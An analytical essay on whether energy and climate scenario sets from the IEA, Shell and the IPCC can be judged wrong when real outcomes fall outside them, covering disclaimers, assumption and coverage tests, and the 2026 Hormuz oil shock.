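# Whether scenarios that disclaim prediction fail when the real outcome falls outside them

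## What a scenario claims, and what it means to miss

A scenario is a description of future events that follow from stated assumptions, and its authors do not claim that those events will happen. Governments, companies and scientific bodies use scenarios for planning. Several are usually published together on a subject such as energy demand or greenhouse gas emissions, and the scenarios from one exercise form a scenario set. The publication normally has a disclaimer near the front stating that the scenarios are not predictions or forecasts.

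When the real outcome falls outside every scenario in a set, the developers can reply that nothing has gone wrong. They worked out what would follow from certain assumptions, never promised that the assumptions would hold, and wanted readers to consider more than one future. Critics think this excuses too much. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) objects that scientists, policymakers, journalists and the public widely treat the results of climate models, which depend on emissions scenarios, as predictive information, and that anyone who commits to a policy is already acting on an expectation. Critics also argue more broadly that people plan within a set's range, the span between its lowest and highest values for a quantity at some date. If the real outcome lies outside that range, they say, the set has failed those people even if its developers disclaimed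 prediction.

A "miss" here is a real outcome that differs from a scenario's value or, for a set of scenarios, falls outside the set's range. The term must stay neutral because whether a miss is a failure is in dispute.

### Scenario, forecast and projection

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with or without a probability. A projection is a number calculated for the future from stated assumptions, whether or not the author expects them to hold.

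Suppose three people write about world coal use in 2040 (the figures are invented). A forecaster expects it to be a third lower than in 2025. An analyst projects that if coal use drops by 2 percent every year from 2025, it will be at 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or about 74 percent, of its 2025 level in 2040. Her calculation is correct even though she may think coal use will fall much faster. A scenario writer describes a world in which the large Asian economies adopt a carbon price in 2030, power companies close plants early, and coal use in 2040 is half its 2025 level.

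Suppose coal use has fallen only 10 percent by 2040. The forecaster was wrong. The analyst's arithmetic still holds, because it covered only the case where coal use fell by 2 percent a year, which evidently didn't happen. To judge the scenario writer, we first need to know whether anyone adopted the carbon price. An assumption test compares a scenario with the outcome only after asking whether the scenario's assumptions came true. If the price was never adopted, the outcome can't test the scenario.

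In practice, publications mix the three. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario in its *Annex I Glossary* as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and technological change. Modelers often convert emissions scenarios into greenhouse gas concentrations and feed those into a climate model, which produces projections. A temperature for 2100 in a news report is therefore usually a projection based on a scenario. It can be wrong if people emit a different amount than the scenario assumes, or if the climate responds to emissions differently than the model projects.

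Some scenario labels imply an expectation. Pielke and Ritchie point out that a "business as usual" or baseline scenario is by definition what its author thinks most likely if nobody acts to change course. Practitioners have also never agreed to exclude forecasts. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide for users, sorts scenario studies by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. The guide includes the first type, forecasts, because many practitioners call them scenarios, but concedes that early scenario developers would not have done so.

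In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Millett (2009) draws on more than 100 of his own scenario projects to argue that all scenarios are conditional forecasts, provided that "forecast" covers any considered expectation about the future. If he is right, the usual disclaimer is narrower than it seems, because scenario writers still expect the result if their assumptions hold, even though they don't necessarily expect the assumptions to hold.

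### From RAND to Shell

The most important of those early developers was Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. In the 1950s he wrote out alternative sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to Millett, he used them to convince the Air Force that different sequences could have very different outcomes. Kahn insisted that the sequences were hypothetical, and he saw no need for probabilities.

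Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024) credits Leo Rosten, a humorist and screenwriter who also worked for RAND, with borrowing the word "scenario" from Hollywood, where it meant an outline for a proposed film and was already a little dated. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* quotes a 1979 remark in which Kahn recalled that his group chose the word deliberately "to deglamorize the concept". They didn't want anyone to presume that a scenario deserved to be taken seriously or reflected the real world, though he said some did.

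RAND was probably not the first to use the word in military talk. DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, a RAND paper, recalled a US Army general asking for the "scenario" of a recent military event in the summer of 1944. DeWeerd had met the term only in radio and movies and thought the general was joking. (The event in question had already happened, so this was a long way from Kahn's use.)

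Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at the oil company Shell, then took the method into business. Kahn's scenarios had described a path, with one event leading to the next. Wilson and Wack instead described alternative end states, with much less concern for the steps that led there. A reader can start checking a path for misses in its first year, but can check an end state only when its date arrives.

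Wilson's team wrote four futures for the American consumer market in 1980 and gave them intuitive probabilities. Wack's team wrote two for international oil up to 2000 and gave them none, a practice Wilson later came to favor. Early developers thus argued over whether to assign probabilities, and the idea of a scenario does not require leaving them out.

### Who publishes scenarios and who reads them

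Wack wrote for Shell's senior managers. He thought they relied far too heavily on financial and statistical forecasts, and he wanted stories to make them rely on forecasts less. That is a large part of why he didn't give them probabilities. Shell's scenario team still works for the company and now also publishes scenarios for outsiders.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has a more public role. Oil-importing countries founded it in 1974, after the 1973 oil shock, and it advises its member governments on energy. It publishes its main scenarios every year in the *World Energy Outlook*, which energy ministries, companies and investors read.

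The IPCC's readers have the most varied needs. Climate modelers need emissions scenarios as inputs, impact researchers need projections of the resulting climate, and governments want to know their options. The IPCC (2023) describes scenarios as a key means of linking its three working groups, which cover the physical climate, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. According to the IPCC's *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*, member governments asked that its sixth assessment focus on options for decarbonization. Pielke notes that a new generation of IPCC scenarios comes out about once a decade, so a scenario that has diverged from events can stay in use for years.

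Wack could correct his readers in person, but an IPCC scenario may reach a city planner by way of a climate model, an impact study and a newspaper, and the disclaimer can get lost at any step. Even experts drop it, as when Pielke and Ritchie judge the IPCC's scenarios against the outlook for coal and cite the IEA "and other energy forecasting groups". Using the IEA's outlook as a yardstick may be sensible, but it treats the outlook as a forecast, which the IEA says it is not.

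### Exploratory and normative scenarios

An exploratory scenario starts from present conditions and traces where given policies or events would lead. A normative scenario starts from a goal, such as net zero emissions in 2050, and works out how to reach it. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) calls the first kind "descriptive" and says that a normative scenario may lead to a future that nobody wants. Pielke uses "outlook scenarios" for those that the IEA bases on current policy. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, puts possible and desirable futures under a single definition, so a reader who sees only the word "scenario" can't tell which kind is meant.

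If an exploratory scenario misses, either an assumption failed (a government changed its policy, say) or the reasoning from the assumptions to the result was flawed. A normative scenario instead claims that a certain path would reach the goal. It can miss because the world didn't take that path, and such a miss doesn't show that the claim was wrong.

That defense works better for some of the IEA's misses than for others. Pielke reviews a comparison by Lopez and colleagues (2025) of the IEA's scenarios with events between 1993 and 2022. In the normative scenarios, world energy demand flattened from about 2020, but real demand kept rising, close to the outlook scenarios. Nuclear generation has stayed below every normative scenario since 2010. Both look like ordinary cases of the world not following the path a scenario described. But the world also added solar capacity much faster than in the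 normative scenarios, which were designed to meet climate goals, so a lack of political will cannot explain that miss.

Pielke sees the solar miss as a failure to imagine how fast the technology and its economics could improve, though he leaves open how much of the solar and nuclear gaps was due to policy, technology, economics or flawed scenarios. The IEA's paths might still have reached their goals, since more than one mix of energy sources can do that, but the miss weakens their implied advice about which mix made sense. A government that relied on that advice would have planned for too much nuclear power and too little solar.

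### One scenario and a whole set

A single scenario nearly always misses. If it gives a number for 2040, the real number will be at least slightly different. If it tells a story, each added step makes the whole story less likely. When ten steps each have an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance that all ten occur is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent. DeWeerd wanted people to judge scenarios more gently than predictions. He argued that one mistake ruins a prediction of a single event, whereas the credible parts of a well-developed scenario make up for a weak one. That seems fair for a war game, where the players mostly need a setting, but the credible parts are less help to a company that built a power plant because of the weak one.

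DeWeerd (1973), in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, objects that the reader has to accept or reject a lone scenario, while a writer who first constructs alternative contexts can offer a range. Suppose three scenarios put some quantity in 2040 at 60, 75 and 90. An outcome of 80 differs from all three but lies inside their range, while an outcome of 95 lies outside it. A coverage test checks only whether the outcome fell inside the range of the whole set, so the set passes at 80 and fails at 95.

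The coverage test is crude. It leaves out the scenarios' assumptions, and a wide enough range will always pass. Adding a scenario can only widen a range or leave it unchanged, so the test can be far easier to pass with the 900 scenarios for cutting emissions covered by the IPCC's fifth assessment than with Wack's two for oil. The test also covers only one quantity at a time. Population, income and emissions could each fall within their ranges, but in a combination that no scenario describes.

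Still, a miss by a whole set of scenarios is harder to excuse than a miss by one. "The assumptions didn't hold" is a good answer for one exploratory scenario, but a weaker one for a set published to try out different assumptions. How much weaker depends on whether the set itself makes a claim about what can happen, and the developers' language supports both readings. The IPCC's 2000 report refers to using alternative scenarios "to describe the range of possible future emissions", which sounds like a claim about limits. In the same discussion, it warns that events most researchers consider rare might happen anyway, with outcomes fundamentally different from those in the model runs. A miss would be easier to excuse for Wack's two futures, which were meant to shake up his managers, because hardly anyone would assume that two stories covered every possibility.

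Developers also have to decide which scenarios belong in a set, and they judge by plausibility, usually without stating a probability. The IPCC's 2000 emissions scenarios were based on scenarios already in the literature, trials with different models, and review by experts and governments. Such a filter removes nonsense, but it probably also removes some of what the experts of the day find hard to believe. DeWeerd recounts that in 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a famous general, wrote an opening for a war game in which Japan launched a surprise air attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers told him that this was too improbable to be a proper basis for a maneuver. Japan attacked the next year. People retell the story because the scenario came true, while the many rejected scenarios that never happened have left no anecdotes. But it does show that the real outcome can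 end up outside a set because colleagues ruled it out after someone had thought of it.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

People on both sides of the dispute tend to answer one question with evidence about another. Documents from the IEA, Shell and the IPCC can show what the developers claim, and so what it is fair to hold them to, but not how people read those documents. Surveys of readers can't settle what a claim of the form "if these assumptions hold, then this result" implies when the assumptions fail, because that is a question of logic.

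Testing whether a published number pulls people's later estimates toward it, an effect known as anchoring, calls for controlled experiments, in which researchers vary what readers see and compare their answers. Experiments are good at isolating a cause, but the participants seldom have a budget or a power plant at stake. Evidence of what ministries and companies do with scenarios therefore has to come from interviews, surveys and records of decisions, where causes are much harder to separate. Comparisons of old scenarios with events show the size and direction of the misses. They cannot show on their own whether a miss was a failure, because that depends on what the authors claimed and what readers did with the scenario.

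## What the IEA, Shell and the IPCC say their scenarios are for

The IEA, Shell and the IPCC all deny that their scenarios are forecasts, but they give different reasons, and each reason excuses some misses better than others. The IEA says outcomes depend on what governments choose. Shell wants its scenarios to stretch its managers' thinking, including to remote events. The IPCC argued in its 2000 report on emissions scenarios that nobody understands the systems behind emissions well enough to predict them.

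### The IEA: outcomes depend on policy

Tim Gould, the IEA's chief energy economist, writes in *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) that none of the scenarios is a forecast. He says that having several lets people explore what different policy choices would mean for energy security, affordability and sustainability.

The 2025 edition has three main scenarios. The Current Policies Scenario counts only the laws and regulations already in place. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have formally proposed or set out in official strategies, but doesn't assume that they meet their more aspirational targets. Both are exploratory. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario is normative and maps a path to that goal. (A smaller normative scenario, new in 2025, covers universal access to electricity by 2035 and clean cooking by 2040.)

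Gould uses Japan's fuel standard to illustrate the difference between the exploratory scenarios. The standard aims for new cars to use about 4 liters per 100 kilometers in 2030, and Japan meets it in both scenarios. Under Current Policies, new cars then stay at about 4 liters, while under Stated Policies they keep improving and reach about 3 liters in 2050.

Many such differences, above all in how fast electric vehicles spread, lead to very different oil markets. Gould discussed these differences with Jason Bordoff on a podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. World oil demand is now about 100 million barrels a day. In the Stated Policies scenario, it flattens at around 102 million by 2030, while under Current Policies it keeps growing, to 113 million in 2050.

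The IEA's scenarios differ in more than policy, which complicates the defense that each should be judged only if governments adopt the policies it assumes. Gould writes that policies shape outcomes without determining them, and the Current Policies Scenario also assumes that weak infrastructure, the cost of connecting new plants to the grid and a lack of finance slow the spread of new technology. He acknowledges that the scenario therefore tends to project slower adoption than the world has seen in recent years.

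This matters most for solar power, which has outgrown even the IEA's normative scenarios. If solar also outgrows the Current Policies Scenario, the IEA would have to show that the barriers it assumed were reasonable, as well as pointing to new laws that governments had passed.

The policy defense also doesn't cover economic growth. According to the IEA's *Context and scenario design*, all the scenarios use the same assumptions about population and GDP, with the world economy growing by an average of 3 percent a year from 2024 to 2030. A deep recession could push energy demand below both exploratory scenarios even if every government did what one of them assumed. The difference between the two shows the effect of policy and technology, so a reader who treats it as the full range of uncertainty about demand will be overconfident.

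The IEA had dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting energy markets and policies were changing rapidly. Gould says the scenario is worth revisiting now that the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed have passed. When the IEA brought it back, it left out the Announced Pledges Scenario, in which countries meet all their energy and climate targets on time, because many governments had yet to announce or update those targets.

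The IEA also faced political pressure. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (2025) quotes a report that some Republicans accused the agency of discouraging investment in fossil fuels by publishing near-term peaks in oil and gas demand. Gould doesn't mention this pressure in the explanation, and the timing isn't enough to show that it worked.

Whatever the motive, the change altered the result of any later coverage test. Bordoff recalled that the previous year's outlook showed demand for all fossil fuels peaking by 2030. An oil market still growing in the 2040s would therefore fall outside the main scenarios of 2024 but not those of 2025. This difference comes from the agency's selection of scenarios, which it could have changed without learning anything new about oil.

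Bordoff asked Gould which exploratory scenario seemed closer to where the world was heading. Gould gave what he called "a very safe answer" about the benefits of having several. He had just said of the choice between them, "we're delegating that choice to the reader".

Leaving readers to judge a scenario's likelihood is consistent with the IEA's disclaimer, but this is the hardest judgment to make, and readers usually know less than the agency does. The IEA also makes part of that judgment itself when it builds the Stated Policies Scenario. It assesses whether market, infrastructure and financial constraints will stop governments from carrying out their plans, and Carbon Brief describes the scenario as including the policies that the agency judges likely to be implemented. The scenario therefore depends partly on what the IEA expects, even though the agency won't say how likely the result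 is.

### Shell: stretching managers' thinking

Of the three, Shell disclaims prediction the most strongly. It says its scenarios are "absolutely not predictions or expectations of what will happen", or even of what will probably happen, and that they aren't statements of what should happen. It also says that all scenarios are likely to be wrong in some way. Shell makes its scenarios to help senior managers think about long-term challenges and consider events that may be only remote possibilities.

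On this view, a scenario can serve its purpose without coming true. Suppose managers read a scenario about a supply cut that never happens, and while discussing it they discover that one refinery depends on a single supplier. The scenario was still worth writing, and Shell could publish many like it without having failed.

The same purpose makes some misses by a whole set of scenarios harder to excuse. If Shell's scenarios are meant to stretch managers' thinking to surprising events, a set that contains nothing like the event that later transforms their business has failed at that purpose. The IEA can at least explain a miss by saying that governments chose differently, but Shell would have to show that the set prepared its managers in some other way.

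Napier Collyns worked on scenarios at Shell before he co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network. In a 2013 promotional video on Shell's site, he says that shale oil and gas have changed energy worldwide, and admits that even the most interesting scenarios of ten or fifteen years earlier "weren't really thinking" of the ways the industry has since developed. Collyns thinks scenarios make people realize that there will be many unexpected developments. That may well be true, but a manager planning a gas terminal in 2000 would still have preferred a scenario that included shale.

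Shell's disclaimer is also a legal notice. The company tells readers that the scenarios are not its strategy or business plan, and it refers them to the kind of cautionary note that listed companies write for investors. Without it, a shareholder might read a scenario of rising oil demand as Shell's forecast. US securities law gives companies some protection against lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they attach meaningful warnings. Shell's lawyers would probably want the disclaimer whatever its planners thought about prediction, so the firm wording is weak evidence of how Shell's managers treat the scenarios.

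### The IPCC: nobody understands the systems well enough

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contains 40 scenarios, in four families, for emissions up to 2100. The IPCC gave none of them a probability because it did not know how population, economic growth and technology would develop and interact.

The IPCC supports this with results from its scenarios, in which very different societies can produce similar emissions and similar driving forces can lead to different emissions. For example, people in all regions have high incomes in two groups of scenarios, but emissions are high in the group where the economy runs largely on fossil fuels and low in the group where most energy comes from other sources. Correctly predicting the growth in incomes therefore wouldn't be enough to predict whether emissions would be high or low.

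The IPCC's position goes further than the IEA's defense. Gould can say that the energy system will develop in roughly a certain way if governments adopt certain policies and certain barriers hold. The IPCC found large uncertainties in emissions even within a single path of social and economic development. If a scenario family's storyline came true but emissions still differed from one of its scenarios, the IPCC could say it had warned of this.

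They also tried to stop readers from inferring probabilities on their own. Total carbon emissions from 1990 to 2100 run from about 770 billion to about 2,540 billion tonnes across the 40 scenarios. The report has a histogram of how many scenarios fall into each part of that span, and it looks a lot like a probability distribution. A note under it warns that no probability should be inferred from how the scenarios are distributed. The warning is correct, since the bars count scenarios and would change if one team ran its model a few more times. (Other researchers soon argued in print that the IPCC should have supplied probabilities itself.)

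### What they claim beyond the disclaimer

The IPCC also says in its 2000 report that its set of scenarios leaves out only outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios in the literature. It says the set covers most of the range of greenhouse gas and sulfur emissions in recent studies.

Read narrowly, both statements describe published studies, so no future event could make them false. But the word "only" suggests a broader reading, which is a claim about likelihood even though it gives no number. If the range leaves out only surprises and disasters, a future with neither should fall inside it.

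The IPCC could defend its scenarios by saying that they exclude surprises if a world war pushed emissions below all of them. That defence would be much weaker if emissions left the range because birth rates or solar panel prices gradually fell. The IPCC could call those surprises too, but if any outcome outside the range counts as a surprise, the statement that the scenarios exclude surprises is empty.

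The range of emissions that experts consider plausible can also change quickly, even without a disaster. The IPCC's 2000 scenarios for sulfur generally lie below the whole range of its previous set, from 1992, because energy systems had changed and governments had become more concerned about local air pollution. For carbon, the highest total rose from 2,140 billion to 2,538 billion tonnes, while the lowest stayed at about 770 billion.

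The IEA calls its *World Energy Outlook* "the most authoritative global source of energy analysis and projections" in the press release for the 2025 edition, *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy* (2025). In the next sentence, it says that none of the three main scenarios is a forecast. Gould writes that people have long recognized the Outlook as the gold standard of long-term energy modeling. In an advance notice for the *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), the IEA promised scenarios that reflect the "wide spectrum of possible outcomes" implied by today's markets and policies.

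None of this strictly contradicts the disclaimer, because an agency can have the best data and the most careful conditional calculations without knowing which conditions will hold. But the description "most authoritative" gives ministers a reason to rely on the numbers, and the IEA should expect them to do so.

The disclaimer is weakest where all the scenarios agree, because for a reader, a finding that holds in every published scenario is very close to a forecast. The IEA reports in the same release that renewables grow faster than any other major energy source in every scenario. It also states, without any condition, that nuclear capacity "is set to increase by at least a third by 2035". Gould's invitation to choose between scenarios doesn't help here, because every choice gives the same answer.

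One such finding, which the IEA published in November 2025, was that all the scenarios indicated ample global supplies of oil and gas in the near term. Within months, war in Iran cut off the Strait of Hormuz, through which around a fifth of the world's traded oil normally passes. By March 2026 the IEA was coordinating the release of 400 million barrels from emergency stocks (Delgado and Arasu, *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'*, Associated Press, 2026). Losses by November came to 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic meters of gas, according to *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

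In its 2025 release, the IEA warned that both markets were exposed to geopolitical risks and that easing supplies were no cause for complacency. The 2024 Outlook had been blunter, calling the potential for near-term disruption high because of conflict in the Middle East and naming the Strait of Hormuz. But the main scenarios of 2025 all described a well-supplied market, so a government that used only the numbers had no notice of the danger. The policy defense doesn't cover this miss very well either, since a war in the Gulf was not among the energy policy choices that the scenarios compared.

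### Can a developer take credit for a hit?

*40 Years of Shell Scenarios* (2013), a commemorative book on Shell's website, presents the 1973 oil shock as a success for the method. In 1972, Wack's team had shown managers a future in which oil was scarce and expensive. Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, during a war with Israel, and the price roughly quadrupled within months.

If scenarios aren't predictions, it's hard to see why one deserves praise for coming true. A company that publishes several scenarios at a time for forty years will sometimes describe something close to what happens. If it celebrates those matches and says the rest were never predictions, its record can only look good. Counting matches in the scenarios' favor is consistent only if misses can count against them.

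The best reply is that Shell deserves credit for being prepared. Its managers had thought through an oil shock, so when one came they recognized it and reacted sooner than their competitors. This claim is compatible with the disclaimer, because a scenario could prepare managers well even if it got the date and the cause wrong and nobody had thought the shock likely.

But a claim about preparedness needs evidence about what managers did, and former Shell planners give somewhat different accounts of 1973. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s but was not at the company during the shock, wrote in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that Shell was the only major oil company emotionally prepared for it. Wack, who was there, claimed less in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, writing that the 1972 scenarios had interested managers but had failed to change behavior in much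 of the company. His team then reworked them so that managers would question their own picture of the oil business.

Wack still believed that the work helped Shell adapt, and he may have been right. However, his account supports only the smaller claim that some managers were readier than they would otherwise have been, not the popular story. Both men also had an interest in the method's reputation, and neither could see how Shell would have done without scenarios.

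Developers who defend their scenarios as preparation can also be faulted when the scenarios leave people unprepared. If Shell gets credit for being prepared for the 1973 oil shock, it should lose some for being unprepared for shale. The same test would apply to the IEA over Hormuz. It could point to its 2024 warning and to the emergency stocks its members had ready. But those stocks go back to the agreement that founded the agency in 1974, long before the Outlook became an annual publication in 1998, so they can't be credited to the scenarios.

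### The 2026 edition

The IEA published its next Outlook in November 2026, during the Hormuz crisis. Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, repeated that it offers multiple scenarios, "none of which are forecasts", as quoted in Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). The Outlook keeps the three main scenarios from 2025. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* that they changed little, even though the agency calls the crisis the largest energy shock in history.

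The IEA has added an Additional Response Case, in which worries about energy security lead governments and markets to speed up electrification and cut their dependence on imported fuel. The Jerusalem Post gives oil demand in this case as 97 million barrels a day in 2035, against just over 101 million under Stated Policies. The addition fits the IEA's defense quite well, because the agency explores what governments might do about the war without claiming that it could have foreseen it. The IEA has also expanded its set of scenarios to include an event that has already happened.

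When Birol spoke for himself, he was less careful and made forecasts. He told Reuters that in his view the energy world would never be the same again, and he said at the launch that he saw no "credible pathway" back to the way it was. Judgments about which pathways are credible also determine which scenarios get into a set, so the expectations of the agency's leaders can shape the range of scenarios even when the agency assigns no probabilities.

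This is all evidence of what the developers intend, but readers may use the scenarios differently. On the day of the launch, Delgado and Arasu's report for the Associated Press carried the subheading "Flagship report forecasts energy future". They wrote that the IEA "forecasts" that oil shipments through Hormuz could fall from 20 million barrels a day before the war to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035. Headwaters Wire gives the same figures but says they apply only if significant risks to shipping are prolonged. Birol's disclaimer was available to both outlets that day, but the Associated Press presented the conditional figures as a forecast.

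## The argument over whether a non-predictive scenario can be wrong

A scenario developer who disclaims prediction still claims that a certain result follows if certain assumptions hold. On this reading a scenario can be wrong, but a real outcome that falls outside it shows this only if the assumptions came true. Often they didn't, and quite often nobody can tell whether they did.

### Assumptions that fail, hold or can't be checked

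In 2002 a small planning office in the Pentagon asked the consultancy Global Business Network what abrupt climate change could mean for national security. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, describes the single scenario the consultants wrote. In it, melting ice in Greenland largely shuts down the circulation of the North Atlantic around 2010. By 2020 Europe is 6°F colder, shortages of food, water and energy have led to violent conflict, and 400 million people have migrated.

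None of this happened, but the circulation didn't shut down either, so the consultants' claim that a shutdown would lead to war and mass migration remains untested.

The scenario may still be a poor one. It described some regions warming by as much as 4 to 5°F a decade before the cooling began, five to ten times the global rate that the IPCC projected. The consultants acknowledged that they were pushing the boundaries of what was plausible, but thought this was defensible in a worst-case scenario. A critic could have disputed that in 2004, without waiting to see what happened by 2020.

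When a scenario's assumptions fail, its developer can also claim no more than that the scenario is untested. In elementary logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. By that rule, every scenario with a failed assumption would be true, including one in which a carbon tax triples coal use. But people who use scenarios mean that the assumptions would have produced the result, which is a stronger claim. If the assumptions failed and the result came about anyway, the developer still can't claim a success.

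Suppose that, in the invented coal scenario, the Asian economies do adopt the carbon price and coal use still falls by only a tenth. The scenario's one claim was that coal use would halve given its assumptions. That claim was wrong, and the disclaimer doesn't excuse it. The writer might reply that halving was only the most likely result under those assumptions, so the miss could be bad luck. That reply is fair for one scenario, but less so if the writer's other scenarios fail in the same way.

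Many assumptions are too vague to be judged right or wrong. *Global-Change Scenarios* notes that a scenario may describe economic growth merely as "high", and that a modeler may enter 4 percent only because the model needs a number. If growth then averages 3 percent, it is unclear whether the assumption held. The vagueness is defensible because a scenario that represents a range of similar futures has a real chance of happening, while one exact path has almost none. But a developer who does not specify the limits of that range can decide afterwards whether the outcome fell within it.

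A very strict assumption test would excuse developers too easily. The IPCC's 2000 scenarios include no new climate policies. Schenk and Lensink (2007) object in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* that a world with no such policy was never likely. In one family of scenarios, governments act against acid rain and other environmental problems but do nothing about greenhouse gases. Once some governments had adopted climate policies, an assumption behind all 40 scenarios was false. If that alone meant the scenarios were untested, no later outcome could count against any of them, even if the policies had changed world emissions by only 1 percent. So we need to know how much the failed assumption affected the outcome.

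### How much of a miss the assumptions explain

Suppose an agency's central scenario puts solar capacity in 2030 at 100 units, and the real figure is 150. The agency attributes the gap to governments adopting stronger policies than it had assumed. It can check this by rerunning the same model with the policies governments actually adopted, changing nothing else. The new run gives 115. Policy therefore explains 15 units of the 50-unit gap, and the agency's defense doesn't account for the other 35.

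Some of the 35 may come from other assumptions. If the agency also enters the real rate of economic growth and gets 125, policy and growth together explain half the gap. But the agency may not be able to separate their effects. Growth might add 6 when the agency changes it alone but 10 when it also enters the new policies, because richer governments can spend more on subsidies.

The agency could also enter the real price of solar panels. The model might then give 148, and the agency could claim that the model had been nearly perfect all along. But the fall in panel prices was probably what readers most needed to know about. Almost any model will reproduce the outcome if its owners can enter enough of that outcome as assumptions. The agency should say in advance which inputs it is only assuming and which it is prepared to defend.

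The engineer Granger Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, quotes a sensible 2009 proposal by Anthony Janetos and colleagues that modelers compare their old results with history, to separate what is hard to project from what should be easier. They give the demise of the Soviet economy as an example of the first, and how strongly energy demand responds to prices as an example of the second. Few people would blame an energy modeler for missing the Soviet collapse, but getting the response to prices badly wrong is harder to excuse, because energy models are built to project that sort of thing.

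A re-run also has a weakness, because it relies on the model whose quality is in dispute. If the model underestimates how well subsidies work, stronger policy caused more than 15 of the gap. That would not excuse the agency, because part of the miss would then come from the reasoning it stood behind rather than the assumptions it disclaimed.

### A range as a claim about coverage

No single path will come true exactly. Morgan gives the mathematical reason in his slides for another talk, *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. For a quantity that can take any value on a continuous scale, the probability of one exact value is zero. A scenario traces a line through a space of many such quantities, so its probability is zero too. Only a region of that space can have a probability above zero, such as all the paths that end with emissions between two stated levels.

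In the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), Morgan's group at Carnegie Mellon University calls this the only strictly correct argument against assigning probabilities to the IPCC's scenarios. The group adds that, as far as it knows, the scenarios' developers never made this argument. It wouldn't have helped them much, because users who ask how likely a scenario is usually want the probability of the range of futures around it.

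Developers sometimes make claims about the range their scenarios cover. The IPCC says in its 2000 report that its 40 scenarios together "encompass the current range of uncertainties" about future emissions that come from the models and from what researchers know about the forces driving them. *Global-Change Scenarios* asks whether readers should take such a range to hold 90 percent of the probability, 99 percent, or all of it, which the IPCC didn't specify.

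Suppose readers take a range as an 80 percent interval, with a 10 percent chance that the outcome falls above it and a 10 percent chance that it falls below. One outcome above the range is then little evidence that the interval was wrong. But the chance of five independent outcomes all landing above their ranges is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000, so if that happened, readers should conclude that the ranges weren't 80 percent intervals.

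Successive editions of a yearly outlook are not independent, however. Suppose five editions, from 2016 to 2020, each give a range for solar capacity in 2025. If a drop in panel prices pushes capacity above the first range, capacity will probably exceed the other four too, because the same team calculated them with much the same model. If all five always missed together, the chance of five misses would be 10 percent, the same as for one. If capacity has an 80 percent chance of exceeding each later range when it exceeds the one before, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 4 percent. A critic who treats the editions as independent would therefore understate the chance of five misses by a factor of about 4,000.

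By 2018 the team could have seen capacity running ahead of the 2016 edition and raised or widened the next range. When misses continue in one direction for years, the natural complaint is that the developers were slow to learn, and the overlap between editions doesn't answer that complaint.

Critics can also find a miss by checking enough quantities. If a set gives a well-calibrated 80 percent interval for each of five independent quantities, the chance that all five outcomes fall inside is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent. A critic who checks all five will therefore find at least one miss about two times in three.

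This arithmetic tests a number that the readers supplied, so a developer who never mentioned 80 percent can answer that the readers misunderstood the range. But if the developer won't endorse even a rough number instead, readers can't tell how much to prepare for outcomes outside the range.

People who do state probabilities usually make their ranges too narrow, so even honest estimates often miss. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making summarizes laboratory studies in which people gave probability distributions for facts such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value should have fallen outside their 98 percent ranges 2 percent of the time, but it did so between 5 and 50 percent of the time, depending on the study.

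Basing a range on published scenarios, as the IPCC did, is only a partial remedy. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns that such scenarios are often copied from one another, because researchers use a prominent scenario as an input or force a new model to reproduce it. Forty published scenarios may reflect only a handful of independent opinions, so a range that covers all forty can still be narrow.

### The 2001 exchange over probabilities

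The climate scientist Stephen Schneider urged the IPCC's expert group to attach subjective probabilities to the 2000 scenarios, but could not persuade it. In a passage from *Nature* in May 2001, which Morgan quotes, Schneider said he saw the logic of avoiding a fruitless debate. But he argued that policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the impacts of climate change might be, and that without them they would have to work out the implicit ones for themselves.

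Inferring probabilities from a set of scenarios can be badly misleading. Suppose five invented scenarios have emissions of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 30. An analyst who counts scenarios would put the chance of emissions above 20 at 20 percent, while one who spreads the probability evenly between 5 and 30 would put it at 40 percent. Neither number reflects any knowledge about emissions. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many users of the IPCC's scenarios used one of these two shortcuts.

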